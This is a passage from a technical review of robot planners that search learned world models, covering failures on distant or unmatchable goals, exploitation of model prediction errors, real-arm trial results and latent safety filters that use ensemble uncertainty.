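| Learned world model | 76% | 40% |
| Real simulator | 92% | 41% |

The simulator has no prediction error to exploit, yet success with it still fell by more than half. Much of the learned model's failure on distant targets can therefore be explained without exploitation. The two rows aren't strictly comparable, because the simulator planner measured the true distance of the hand, gripper and objects from the target, while the other planner measured latent distance. But the drop in the simulator row doesn't depend on that comparison.

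Distance to a far-off target is a poor way to judge the next few steps. A gripper may have to move into position before it can grasp an object, and this can at first take it farther from the final state. The scores of candidate plans also get closer together when the target is farther away. On one task, the best of 100 random plans scored 40% below their average when the target was 5 steps ahead, but only 3% below when it was 20 steps ahead. With scores this close, even a small prediction error can change which plan wins. If the plans would really end at similar distances from the target, choosing the wrong one adds little distance, though it could still produce a very different movement.

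The paper also tested how well the learned model ranks actions that are known to work. At points along successful demonstrations on four door and drawer tasks, the researchers compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random sequences. The model scored 0.5% of the random sequences above the expert's when the target was 5 steps ahead, 5% at 10 steps and 33% at 20 steps; random ranking would give 50%. For closing a drawer, it scored 75% of the random sequences above the expert's at 20 steps. When the researchers extended the rollout to 20 steps, the expert's actions scored better than every random sequence on all four tasks. The model's predictions were good enough to identify the right actions, but five steps were too few for their benefit to show up in the score.

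Better predictions and more search didn't solve this problem. A predictor with 81 times as many parameters made smaller errors but could not rank actions reliably for any more distant target. A search with ten times as many candidates solved none of 60 episodes on three difficult tasks, the same as the ordinary search.

Prediction error seems to matter more once the rollout can reach the target. On eight of the tasks, with the target 20 steps ahead, extending the rollout from 5 to 20 steps raised success from 17% to 37% with the learned model and from 4% to 55% with the simulator. The gain was much smaller with the learned model, probably in part because its errors made the planner miss some working plans. The simulator planner solved 41% of episodes across all 16 tasks, so these eight were unusually hard for it, and its 4% doesn't mean that errors help with short rollouts.

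In another test, the planner received only an image of the completed task. With five-step rollouts, it succeeded in 23% of episodes when it saw only the first observation and in 30% when it replanned from a new observation at every control step. A 30-step rollout with new observations and the same total computation raised success to 47%. Without new observations, however, a longer rollout cut success at closing a door from 85% to 35%, perhaps because prediction errors had more steps to build up.

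All these figures measure how often the planners succeed, and two planners that fail equally often may fail in different ways. With exact predictions, an arm might hover at the nearest point its short plans can find. With a learned model, it might keep reaching for an object that the model wrongly predicts the arm will move. The simulator comparison therefore limits how many failures prediction error can account for, but it doesn't show how the robot moved in the failures that remain.

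#### Recordings of a real robot

The same paper repeated its ranking test on 2,958 recordings of a real robot arm, a WidowX, from the BridgeData V2 dataset. The learned predictors ranked the recorded actions reliably only for targets up to five frames (one second) ahead, and some were unreliable even within that range. V-JEPA-2-AC, which its developers had trained on recordings of a different robot, favoured the recorded actions for targets one frame ahead but was close to chance at ten frames.

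In this test, the researchers scored old recordings and did not move the arm. The result suggests that the difficulty with distant targets also affects real camera images, but it does not show what a planner would have made the arm do. The dataset also has no success labels, and some of the recorded actions may have been poor, so a model that ranked those below a random sequence would not necessarily be wrong.

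#### Metaworld's standard protocol

Metaworld's standard protocol is a more extreme case because it sets the goal 100 simulator steps away, while the planner that Jia and colleagues tested makes six-step plans that cover only 30. The planner failed 44 episodes. In each one, the search found at least one candidate whose predicted cost was no higher than that of the expert's first 30 actions. Adding excerpts from other demonstrations to the candidates made no difference.

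The known-solution test described earlier doesn't apply here, because the expert's first 30 actions don't solve a 100-step task. Applying it would give 44 scoring failures, but even an exact model might rank those actions below a plan that moves the hand straight towards its final position and leaves the object behind. Jia and colleagues compared predicted and realised costs on Metaworld in 30-step tasks, where the goal was within reach, so those costs can't be carried over to goals 100 steps away.

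### Runs that end farther from the goal

In the two-room task, many failed runs took the agent away from its goal. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a reproduction of LeWorldModel whose planner looks 25 steps ahead. The planner reached 47 of 50 goals (94%) taken from 25 steps later in a recording, but only 13 of 50 (26%) taken from 100 steps later. The 37 failed runs at 100 steps started 71 to 170 units from the goal and ended 115 to 193 units away. In 26 of them, the agent finished farther from the goal than it began, at a median of 1.41 times the starting distance.

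These goals were closer than "100 steps" suggests. With a different cost function, the same model usually reached them in 24 to 49 steps, or one to two rollouts.

Singh blames the latent distance. To test this distance without planning, Singh encoded images of recorded positions and, for 7,140 pairs, compared the distance between the positions in the rooms with the distance between their encodings in the latent space.

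| True distance | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

As the agent's distance from the goal increases, latent distance rises quickly at first, levels off at about 80 units and falls slightly beyond 120. An agent far from its goal could therefore lower its cost by moving farther away, even if the model predicted every state correctly. Consistent with this, the planner reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100, and 6% of those between 100 and 140.

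The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment that changed only the planner's cost function. Singh trained a small network to estimate how many steps separate two images and used its estimate in place of latent distance. The planner reached 49 of the 50 distant goals with the same encoder, predictor and search. It solved 37 episodes that it had failed with latent distance, and failed one that it had solved before.

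Singh also checked the predictor by rolling it out on recorded actions. After 25 steps, its error was 9% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and after 75 steps it was 19%. These low errors don't rule out exploitation, because a planner may choose actions unlike the recorded ones. The successful repair doesn't rule it out either, because the old cost might have favoured plans that the model mispredicts and the new cost might not. The experiment described earlier from *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* is better evidence against exploitation. In the same task, exact predictions slightly lowered success when the planner used straight-line latent distance.

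The latent distances better explain why the planner fails to find distant goals than why it moves away from them. The decline beyond 120 units is less than 4%, which seems a weak explanation for the planner crossing a room. The decline could be steeper for particular goals than it is on average over all pairs. The wall between the rooms may also matter. Two positions on opposite sides of the wall had, on average, a 4% smaller squared latent distance than two positions in the same room at the same true distance, although the route between them is longer.

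A comparison of four trained models supports the same conclusion. Their success rates on distant goals were 80%, 66%, 26% and 14%, and the rank correlation between latent and true distance fell in the same order, from 0.87 to 0.42. Of the three models with a reported one-step error, the least accurate did best and the most accurate came second, so the figures don't fully support Singh's claim that success ran opposite to prediction accuracy. The four models also differed in other ways, including how many past images they used, so we can't be sure that the distance measure caused the ranking.

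Prediction error did seem to matter on the weights that LeWorldModel's developers released. Success on distant goals rose from 14% to 70% when the planner measured distance between positions decoded from the latent states, but only to 34% when it used a learned estimate of the number of steps. Singh attributes the difference to that model's less accurate predictions. The learned estimate became unreliable on predicted states that differed from encodings of real images, so fixing the distance measure can give a planner a new error to exploit.

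If Singh's explanation is right, the agent may have walked away from its goal for 150 steps without exploiting an error in the world model. The model may have predicted each move correctly while the cost function wrongly scored it as progress. This behavior looks much like that of an agent pursuing a false prediction.

### Goal encodings that no plan can match

A goal may be physically easy to reach yet have an encoding that no predicted state resembles. Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling World Models*, came across this by accident in FourRooms, a 13 by 13 grid in which an agent walks to a goal cell. They had ended each training episode when the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded transitions started with the agent on the goal.

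The encoder's original training data never showed the agent on the goal. A readout recovered the agent's position from the latent state with an error of about 0.005 cells when the agent was anywhere else, but the error was 10.5 cells when it was on the goal. No imagined plan could therefore appear to end at the goal, and the planner's success rate was zero. After the researchers let the agent walk through the goal during data collection, success rose to 100% in every run. The usual measures of prediction and position accuracy did not change, because they never included the agent on the goal.

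This was a scoring failure in which the encoding made the right plan look bad, so the planner had to choose among the rest. It differs from the exploitation in the earlier replays, where the model made a bad plan look good. Li and colleagues don't describe where the agent went in FourRooms. In their main tests on the same grid, random moves reached the goal in 18% to 28% of episodes, so an agent that never reached it was probably not moving at random. It may have stayed in one place or repeatedly headed for the wrong location.

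The same paper also reports an experiment with a familiar, reachable goal. A planner controlled Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm whose tip must touch a target. The arm typically came within about 0.15 of the target and then drifted to a final distance of 1 to 5. With a tolerance of 0.3, the planner succeeded in 10% of episodes, while random actions succeeded in 57%. A search 32 times as large didn't help. In earlier versions of the model, longer rollouts made the results worse, as we would expect from a search through an inaccurate model. Li and colleagues consider model error the likely but unproven cause. Because the arm drifted away from a goal it could reach, drifting by itself isn't evidence that a goal is out of reach.

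#### Averaged goals

A system can also create an unmatchable goal by averaging. Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026), in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, built world models that take in point clouds, sets of 3D points like those from a laser scanner, instead of camera images. To avoid needing a scan of the finished task, they trained a network to turn a target position for a cube into a goal latent state. The position doesn't determine the whole scene, because the robot's arm could be in many poses when the cube is there. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore learns the average

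$$m(c) = \mathbb{E}[\,z \mid c\,],$$

where $c$ is the target position and $z$ runs over the latent states of all recorded scenes with the cube at that position. The average of several arm poses in latent space need not be the encoding of any pose.

The researchers compared this averaged goal with several alternatives on the cube task, using a model called Point-Delta-JEPA.

| How the planner gets its goal | Success |
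|---|---|
| Encoded scan of the real goal scene | 84.2% |
| Network that sees the target and the current scene | 82.4% |
| Network that sees only the target and samples one latent state | 78.8% |
| Network that sees only the target and gives the average | 72.0% |
| No goal, random actions | 46.0% |

Planning toward the averaged goal solved about 12 percentage points fewer episodes than planning toward a real scan. Random actions already solve 46% of episodes, so this loss is almost a third of what planning adds. Averaging may not explain all of it, because a network that samples a single latent state instead of averaging also did somewhat worse without the current scene as input, perhaps because its goals included an arm pose far from the present one. The averaged goal barely changed the success rate of a second model, Point-LeWM (65.2% against 65.4%). In three other tasks, the target fixed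 the position of everything that moves, and leaving out the current scene made little difference.

A short calculation suggests why averaged goals do so little harm. For any predicted end state $\hat z$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert \hat z - z \rVert^2 \mid c\bigr] = \lVert \hat z - m(c) \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert z - m(c) \rVert^2 \mid c\bigr].$$

The last term doesn't depend on the plan, so ranking plans by their distance to the averaged goal is the same as ranking them by their average squared distance to all the real scenes that count as success. The planner aims for a compromise arm pose but still the right cube position. The averaged goal also leaves a gap that no accurately predicted plan can close, so prediction errors can sometimes determine which plan is chosen. Oberweger and colleagues didn't execute plans to compare predicted and realised costs, so we don't know how many of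 the extra failures came from such errors.

Other unmatchable goals, such as the blurred subgoals that Caselli and colleagues' planner found by searching over macro-actions, can do more damage than an average of real scenes. The search can return any vector that the model scores well, whether or not it summarises real scenes.

Sensor noise can also produce unfamiliar goals. In the two-room task, Oberweger and colleagues added slight noise to the agent's scans, and Point-LeWM kept 80% of its usual success rate. When they also added the same noise to the goal scan, it kept only 62%. Replacing the noisy goal scan with target coordinates brought the figure back to 80%. The world model was trained without noisy scans, so the goal's encoding was probably some distance from any encoding the model would predict.

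Unfamiliar goals don't always cause failure. In the training recordings, every goal had the cube on the table, but Oberweger and colleagues also asked the planner to lift it up to 32 cm. With rebuilt scans of these scenes as goals, the arm brought the cube within 4 cm of the target at some point in 94% of 795 trials. In 35 of these trials, the arm could physically reach the target, but the target lay outside the sensor's view, so the goal scan didn't contain the cube. The planner still succeeded in 89% of them, probably because the visible part of the arm was enough to show where the gripper should go.

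### Physically impossible goals

None of these experiments gave the planner a physically impossible goal, such as a jar on a shelf too high for the arm or a block inside a solid wall. The closest case is the AntMaze planner described earlier, whose upper levels sometimes chose subgoals that appeared to lie inside walls. These subgoals were rare even in failed attempts, so they can't explain most of the planner's failures.

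A robot's response would probably depend on what its model has learned about the obstacle. With an accurate model, the arm should stretch towards the shelf and stop. If every recording shows the jar rising whenever the arm pushes upwards, the planner may instead hold the arm against its mechanical stop. This could damage the motors, although an observer might take either response for a harmless stall.

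An experiment could separate these possibilities with tools that researchers already use in simulators.

1. Build pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the goal is possible. In some pairs the reason should be visible, such as a passage that is open in one task and blocked in the other. In others it should be hidden, such as a cube that is loose in one task and glued down in the other. An accurate model could predict the first kind of failure from an image, but no model could predict the second before the robot's first attempt.
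2. Run the same planner on both tasks in each pair, once with the learned model and once with the simulator as an exact predictor. Keep the encoder, the distance and the search unchanged.
3. Record the predicted and realised cost of every plan, and let the robot replan for long enough to reveal any repeated cycle.
4. Record the commands, contact forces, collisions and distance to the goal, with limits fixed in advance. Include a robot that holds still for comparison, since doing nothing may be the best response to an impossible goal.

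These records would tell the four outcomes apart.

| Outcome | Movement | Predicted and realised costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling | The robot stops short of the goal | About equal |
| Wandering | The robot keeps moving without lasting progress | About equal |
| Pursuing a false prediction | Either of the above | Realised cost is well above predicted cost in plan after plan |
| Harmful motion | Any movement that breaks a limit | Either pattern |

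If unreachable goals make exploitation worse, the learned model's optimism should be higher on the impossible task in each pair than on the possible one. With the exact predictor, optimism is zero by construction, so any wandering or harmful motion must come from the distance, the search or the lack of a rule for giving up. The glued cube would also test whether replanning helps. A planner that keeps no record of failed attempts may pull at the cube again after every new image, and the force readings would show whether it pulls harder each time.

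## Evidence from physical robots

Planners that search learned models can control real robot arms, and the failures reported in trials are mostly missed grasps and near misses. But we can't learn from these trials how often model errors lead to erratic or unsafe motion, because the researchers chose goals the robot could reach, usually kept its actions within narrow limits, and counted successes instead of bad movements. They also couldn't replay rejected plans as easily as in a simulator, so they seldom know whether the model had overestimated how well a failed plan would work.

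### Earlier reports from engineers

*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reviews the team's own experiments at Google, X, Stanford and Berkeley. One method, visual foresight, was an early planner that used a learned model. A robot practised unattended in front of a bin and learned to predict its camera images. By planning with these predictions, it could put an apple on a plate or fold a pair of shorts. The review reports that the planner could exploit errors in the model and in the score, which made its performance inconsistent. It does not report how often this happened.

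Ibarz and colleagues call model exploitation a real and well-known problem. To reduce it, they trained on varied data, collected more data wherever the planner exploited the model, and kept the search close to the training data. Short horizons and frequent replanning helped the robot recover.

The engineers also relied on other safeguards. In grasping experiments, software rejected any sampled action that would take the arm outside the space above the bin. It could also limit the arm's speed, and a force sensor could stop the arm on impact. In most robot-learning experiments of the time, one person watched each robot and stopped it when it became unsafe. The number of stops doesn't show how often planners exploited model errors, because learning robots also moved badly for other reasons. For example, many learning algorithms add random noise to a robot's actions so that it tries new things,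 and this noise can cause motions jerky enough to damage a gearbox.

### Short plans towards nearby goals

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of V-JEPA-2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories. Jia and colleagues later tested the same model in simulated kitchens. The training data, about 62 hours of video of the same type of arm, included neither laboratory. The planner received a goal image and searched for actions with CEM, using 800 samples in each of 10 rounds. It planned only one action ahead and replanned after each action. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, and the arm finished each movement before it received the next command.

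The researchers ran 10 trials of each task in each laboratory.

| Task | Successes in lab 1 | Successes in lab 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Grasp a cup | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Grasp a box | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Move while holding a cup | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Move while holding a box | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pick up and place a box | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

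In total, the planner succeeded in 97 of 140 trials. Assran and colleagues attribute the failures to slightly wrong actions on objects that leave little room for error. To grasp the cup, the gripper has to put one finger inside and close on the rim, so a small error makes it miss. To grasp the box, it has to open wide enough to fit around the sides.

The search had little room to exploit the model. A plan consisted of seven numbers (three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper), compared with 125 in the simulated cube task. With a horizon of one, the model never had to predict from its own predictions. The researchers also limited each action to a movement of about 13 cm, because larger movements were rare in the training data. This matches a limit of 7.5 cm along each of three axes ($7.5\sqrt{3} \approx 13$).

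They also kept the targets close. For pick-and-place, they gave the planner images of the grasp, the object near its destination, and the finished task. The planner pursued these goals for 4, 10 and 4 actions respectively.

The model still made errors that could send the arm the wrong way. It had to infer the robot's "left" and "forward" from a single camera, often without seeing the robot's base. With a badly placed camera, the planner could choose a movement that the model predicted would approach the goal but that went off to one side. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well for all their experiments, so they had already reduced this error when they measured the reported success rates.

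Replanning can correct smaller errors. In one reaching task, the arm needed to move 10 cm, but the predicted cost was lowest for a movement of about 5 cm. An arm that makes this movement stops about halfway, then replans from its new position and moves again. In the three plotted reaching runs, the arm moved steadily closer to its goal and ended within 4 cm of it.

### Longer tasks from a single goal image

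*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested the same kind of planner without the intermediate images, and it failed every pick-and-place trial. The researchers compared it with a two-level planner that, like Caselli and colleagues', chooses subgoals by searching over learned macro-actions. They ran each planner five times on each of 27 start-and-goal pairs, using a Franka arm.

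| Task | Single-level planner | Two-level planner |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a cup | 0 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Pick up and place a box | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Open or close a drawer | 10 of 35 | 25 of 35 |

Although the single-level planner looked six actions ahead and scored 36,000 candidates for each decision, it succeeded only in two drawer tasks that it could solve with a straight push or pull. In the other tasks, the arm first had to make the scene look less like the goal image, for example by moving to the cup instead of the cup's destination.

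When the researchers added a photograph of the grasp as an intermediate goal, the single-level planner succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. They conclude that the world model was good enough and that the planner failed because it took greedy shortcuts. This agrees with the simulator experiments on distant goals, but it doesn't rule out that the planner exploited model errors. A nearer goal removes the need for a detour, but it also makes the planner less likely to choose a plan whose predicted cost is too low. The researchers would have had to compare the predicted and realised costs of the failed plans to separate the two explanations.

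On every pair, the single-level planner either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five, and the two-level planner did so on 21 of 27 pairs. CEM draws new random samples on every run, so the results should have varied more if it had chosen bad plans mostly by chance. A repeatable cause seems more likely, such as the distance measure or a systematic prediction error. But the outcomes don't show whether the arm moved the same way each time, because different movements can all end in failure.

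To avoid strange subgoals, the two-level planner also kept each of the four numbers in a macro-action between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the values seen late in training. Limiting each number separately still allows combinations that never occurred in training, but four numbers leave much less room for them than the 32 in Caselli and colleagues' macro-actions. The paper attributes the remaining failures mainly to near misses and to visual imprecision, such as errors in judging depth.

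In the one case of serious physical damage that the paper describes, the robot destroyed a drawer while running Octo, a policy that turns images directly into actions without searching a world model. Damage during a trial therefore does not by itself show that a planner exploited errors in its model.

### Keeping the search close to recorded actions

A cap on each movement limits its size but doesn't make it resemble anything in the training data. *WorldPlanner* (Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search more closely. A person drove a robot arm around a board for about four hours with no particular task in mind. The researchers used the recordings to train a world model that predicts images and an action sampler that proposes movements like the operator's.

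The planner builds a tree of possible futures. Each branch is a short action sequence from the sampler, and the planner spends more time on branches that have led to good predicted outcomes. Because the sampler proposes familiar movements, the world model should make fewer wild predictions, or hallucinations. This is plausible, but the experiments don't include an unrestricted search for comparison. The sampler could also propose an ordinary push whose effect the model predicts incorrectly.

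Khorrambakht and colleagues measured their main success rates inside the world model that the planner had searched, not on a robot. For 100 starting positions of a T-shaped block, the better version of the planner brought the block within 5 cm of its target 92% of the time, compared with 70% for a policy trained on human demonstrations. If the model wrongly predicted that a push would work, the plan still counted as a success, so exploitation would have raised the score.

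The paper shows three runs in which the physical robot executed plans from different starting positions. A second controller followed the plan, took a new image after every 0.4 seconds of movement, and called for a new plan if the block strayed too far. These runs show that the method can work with frequent correction, but they don't establish how often it fails.

*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner only to help another controller recover. An existing policy runs the robot, and a learned value estimates how close that policy is to completing the task. If the value suggests that the policy has gone off course, the planner searches a world model for a short correction and then returns control to the policy. The planner's cost function sums the same learned value over the predicted states.

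The planner's search starts from the action the policy would have taken. Crosby and colleagues measured which changes tend to occur together in recorded actions, and let the planner vary its plans only in those combinations. In one simulated setting, this reduced 60 numbers to 13 directions of variation. The planner left the gripper command unchanged. They write that restricting the search in this way reduces exploitation without eliminating it. Their evidence is indirect because they compared success rates rather than the errors of the chosen plans. On four simulated tasks, the restricted search succeeded in 80.9% of trials, against 76.2% for a search that used generic smooth noise.

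In a larger simulated test, they ran 3,000 trials with and without the planner, using the same starting positions and random seeds, so the paired runs were identical until the planner intervened. The planner rescued 369 runs that would have failed and ruined 102 that would have succeeded. It intervened in about 16% of the runs that were going to succeed, and roughly three in ten of those interventions caused a failure. Some of the 102 failures may be due to errors in the learned value rather than the world model.

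Exploitation was clear in a task where a robot had to put a thin wine bottle on a cabinet. The world model sometimes predicted that a grasp would succeed when it failed, and the resulting plans sometimes tipped the bottle over. The planner rescued 9 of 300 runs on this task and ruined 12.

A real Franka arm had 30 seconds to open a lunchbox with a cloth lid. The policy alone succeeded in 40% of 120 trials, and the policy with the planner succeeded in 60% of 50 trials, a difference unlikely to be chance. All 16 trials in which the planner never intervened succeeded. Of the 34 in which it intervened, 14 succeeded and 20 failed. The trials with and without the planner weren't paired, so we can't tell whether the planner caused any of the 20 failures or just failed to prevent them. But the researchers list exploitation of compounding model errors among the method's limitations.

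### Predicting success for actions that fail

A planner can't avoid a bad plan if its model predicts the same result for good and bad actions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *World Models Dream of Success*. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for instance by weakening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist. They then executed the altered actions to see which ones failed, and generated the world model's predictions for them.

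They call the share of failing action sequences that a model scores as successes its "optimism". "False-success rate" is a clearer name, because this is a rate and not a difference in costs. If a model outputs a value for the expected outcome, a failing sequence counts as a false success when its value is above 0.5. If a model predicts images, the sequence counts as one when the predicted end state is closer to the recorded successful outcome than to the recorded failed one.

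In LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, a released model called Cosmos Policy had a false-success rate of 79% on 484 failing sequences. It gave successful and failing actions almost the same average value, 0.603 and 0.601. On another group of LIBERO tasks, its false-success rate was 2.5%, but it also labelled nearly all successful actions as failures. The model overestimated success only on the first group, but on both it could hardly distinguish successful actions from failing ones.

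Xu and colleagues retrained the model on altered demonstrations, some of which still succeeded. Across four retrained versions, the false-success rate on the 484 sequences fell to between 30% and 43%, compared with 80% after the same amount of training on the original data. In the main version, the share of successful actions wrongly labelled as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

The hardware tests used a Franka Research 3 arm and Ctrl-World, a model that predicts video. The robot carried out the demonstrations and the altered versions, and the model then predicted the result of each sequence. After adapting to the scene from successful demonstrations alone, Ctrl-World gave success-like predictions for 65 of 71 failed attempts to pick up and place a cup. On 30 failures from demonstrations kept out of training, a model trained further on successes only gave success-like predictions for 27, compared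 with 10 for a model that also trained on altered demonstrations.

These counts depend on the distance measure. Three people watched predicted videos for 15 of the failing sequences without knowing which model had made them. For the model that had only adapted to the scene, the majority saw success in 8 of the 15 videos, while the distance measure counted 13 as successes. After retraining, the majority saw success in none of the videos, while the measure still counted 6. The improvement looks real, but the count of 65 out of 71 is probably higher than a viewer would give.

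Researchers made the actions by altering demonstrations, and no planner chose them, so 65 of 71 is not a rate of exploitation. A search might find failing plans with even better scores, or a working plan that scores better still. The study also found no clear benefit for control. In RoboCasa, one retrained version was better at distinguishing the original actions from altered ones, but its success at opening a drawer fell from 28 to 17 out of 30.

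### What action limits and chosen goals hide

The table shows how much planning the robots actually did, and under what conditions.

| Source | Trials with a planner available | Goal | Restriction on the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assran and colleagues | 140 | Goal images, with intermediate images for pick-and-place | About 13 cm per action |
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | 270 with a single goal image | Objects moved, or drawers opened and closed | Upper level kept to the training range of macro-actions |
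| Khorrambakht and colleagues | 3 shown | Block at the centre of a board | Plans built from actions like the operator's |
| Crosby and colleagues | 50, with interventions in 34 | Lunchbox open within 30 seconds | Corrections near the policy's own action |
| Xu and colleagues | None | Cup or cube task already demonstrated | No search |

Every goal in these experiments appears to have been physically achievable. The main results are success rates or prediction scores and don't count jerky motions, collisions, broken limits or human stops, so we can't assume that none occurred. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 163 works and likewise concludes that the field needs measurements connecting models' behaviour to safety in operation. Even if observers had recorded no collisions in 140 independent trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as about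 2%.

The limit on each action makes exploitation harder to see. If an arm moves a short distance $r$ at an angle $\theta$ to the direction of its goal, its progress is about $r\cos\theta$. The limit keeps $r$ small, but the planner still chooses $\theta$, so an arm with a 13 cm limit can move 13 cm directly away from its goal. Over the 18 actions of a pick-and-place trial, such movements could add up to more than 2 metres if the arm had room. A single one could also knock over a cup or press the arm into a table.

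Without a limit on action size, a planner might exploit a model error by choosing a large, erratic swing. A limit excludes that swing from the search, but the same kind of error may still lead to a small step in the wrong direction. The planner may correct that step after the next image, and the trial may still count as a success. The limit could also reduce exploitation itself by keeping actions close to the training data. Success rates can't show how much of the improvement comes from less exploitation and how much comes from errors that are smaller and easier to correct.

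Choosing nearby goals has a similar effect because it mostly avoids the situation where theory predicts the most trouble. The single-level pick-and-place trials came closest to that situation, but only because the task needed a detour.

Limits on speed and workspace are still sensible safeguards. But Ibarz and colleagues point out that geometric checks protect only the parts of the scene that engineers have modelled, so they don't protect a loose object in the way. A force sensor can stop the arm after contact, and robot safety filters, such as the one in *When World Models Lie* (2026), are designed to intervene before a failure.

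Researchers could measure exploitation better without new robot trials. When a planner looks one action ahead, as in V-JEPA-2-AC's trials, the next camera image shows the real outcome of the whole plan. If the logs contain the images and the predicted costs, researchers can calculate the optimism of every executed action. They could then check whether the actions with the highest optimism were the ones that moved the arm away from its goal.

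## Safety tests that count collisions and other violations

The experiments described so far mostly counted missed goals. Five studies instead count collisions, toppled objects and broken limits. They show that model errors can cause these violations, often without the planner exploiting the errors. Some violations happened because the latent state left out an obstacle, and many others came from executing plans that had already failed the planner's own safety check. Only one of the five included unreachable goals.

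### How a latent safety filter works

A latent safety filter checks each action that a planner, policy or human operator proposes, and replaces any action that it expects to lead to failure. Its developers first train a classifier that gives each latent state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if something has already gone wrong. They then train a value function $V$, which estimates the worst margin the robot will meet from $z$ onwards if it acts as safely as it can. Leaving out a discount factor,

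$$V(z) = \min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(\hat z')\bigr\},$$

where $\hat z'$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$. Because of the minimum, one toppled vase counts as a failure however well the rest of the run goes. The filter lets an action through if the value of the predicted next state is above a small threshold. Otherwise the robot takes the action with the highest predicted value, which a backup policy supplies.

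Developers train the value function and the backup policy on the world model's predictions, so where the model underestimates danger, they do too. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a world model trained on data that never showed a simulated car entering a certain hazard. When the car entered the hazard in a rollout, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe spot. A value function trained on such rollouts rates the approach to the hazard as safe. The backup policy picks the action with the safest predicted outcome, so it is also subject to the optimizer's curse.

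### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, treats a prediction as a failure if the model has too little data to support it. To detect such predictions, they train an ensemble, a group of five or ten small networks that each predict the next latent state from the current state and action. The networks start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. The uncertainty is

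$$u = H\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat f_k\Bigr) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k H(\hat f_k),$$

where $\hat f_k$ is the distribution that network $k$ predicts and $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. The subtraction removes the randomness that each network predicts by itself and leaves their disagreement.

Ensemble disagreement depends on the action as well as the state, so it can flag a wrong prediction even when the predicted scene looks ordinary. In one test, a simulated car stayed safe in 97% of runs with ensemble disagreement, compared with 64% with a detector that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar.

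UNISafe treats a step as a failure if $u$ exceeds a threshold. Seo and colleagues set this threshold by conformal prediction, a way of choosing thresholds from held-out data. In the hardware experiment, for each of 30 held-out trajectories, they found the level that 90% of its steps stayed below. They used the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as the threshold. For a new trajectory from the same source, there is then at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of the steps will be below the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch unfamiliar dangers.

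In the hardware experiment, a Franka arm pulled a block from a Jenga tower and placed it on top. The researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower and let a filter override the actions. The tower fell in 82% of replays with a filter that lacked the uncertainty term and in 8% with UNISafe. The researchers gave the simpler filter a higher threshold so that it would intervene more readily.

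In larger simulated tests, an arm had to pull out the middle block of three without dropping the top one. The table shows how often the arm failed with each of two policies, one learned by trial and error and the other by imitating safe demonstrations. The harder version of the task varied the blocks' size, weight and friction.

| Policy and task | No filter | Filter without uncertainty | UNISafe |
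|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error, standard | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Imitation, standard | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Trial and error, harder | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Imitation, harder | 58% | 62% | 31% |

The imitating policy failed more often with the simpler filter than with no filter. Seo and colleagues show a run in which the filter detected the danger too late and then proposed abrupt, unsafe actions. This is a rare direct report of a planner exploiting world-model errors when its goal is out of reach, although they don't say how often it happened. UNISafe had lower failure rates, but 8% to 31% of its runs ended in neither success nor failure, compared with at most 20% for the simpler filter.

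These results indicate that many of the failures came from the model's overly optimistic predictions about unfamiliar actions, since the uncertainty term was the main difference between the two filters. The car experiments support this. When the training data included few trajectories that entered the hazard, UNISafe identified unsafe states much more accurately than the simpler filter, but with 500 or more random trajectories the two were equally accurate. The tasks all appear to have been achievable, so the study provides no evidence about unreachable goals.

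### Becoming more cautious after an error

The models in an ensemble can all make similar wrong predictions. *When World Models Lie* shows this with a simulated car that crosses a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

The paper's own filter uses errors that the robot has already observed. After each step, it measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one encoded from the new image. From these errors it sets a radius $q$, and it then judges the next action by the worst value within that distance of the prediction:

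$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z \rVert \le q} V(z).$$

The radius is a percentile of past errors, initially the 80th. Each time an error exceeds the radius, the percentile rises by four points, and each time one doesn't, it falls by one point. The two changes balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. A cap on the radius keeps the search from reaching latent states that match no real scene, which would make the filter needlessly cautious. The radius starts at this cap, before the filter has any past errors to use.

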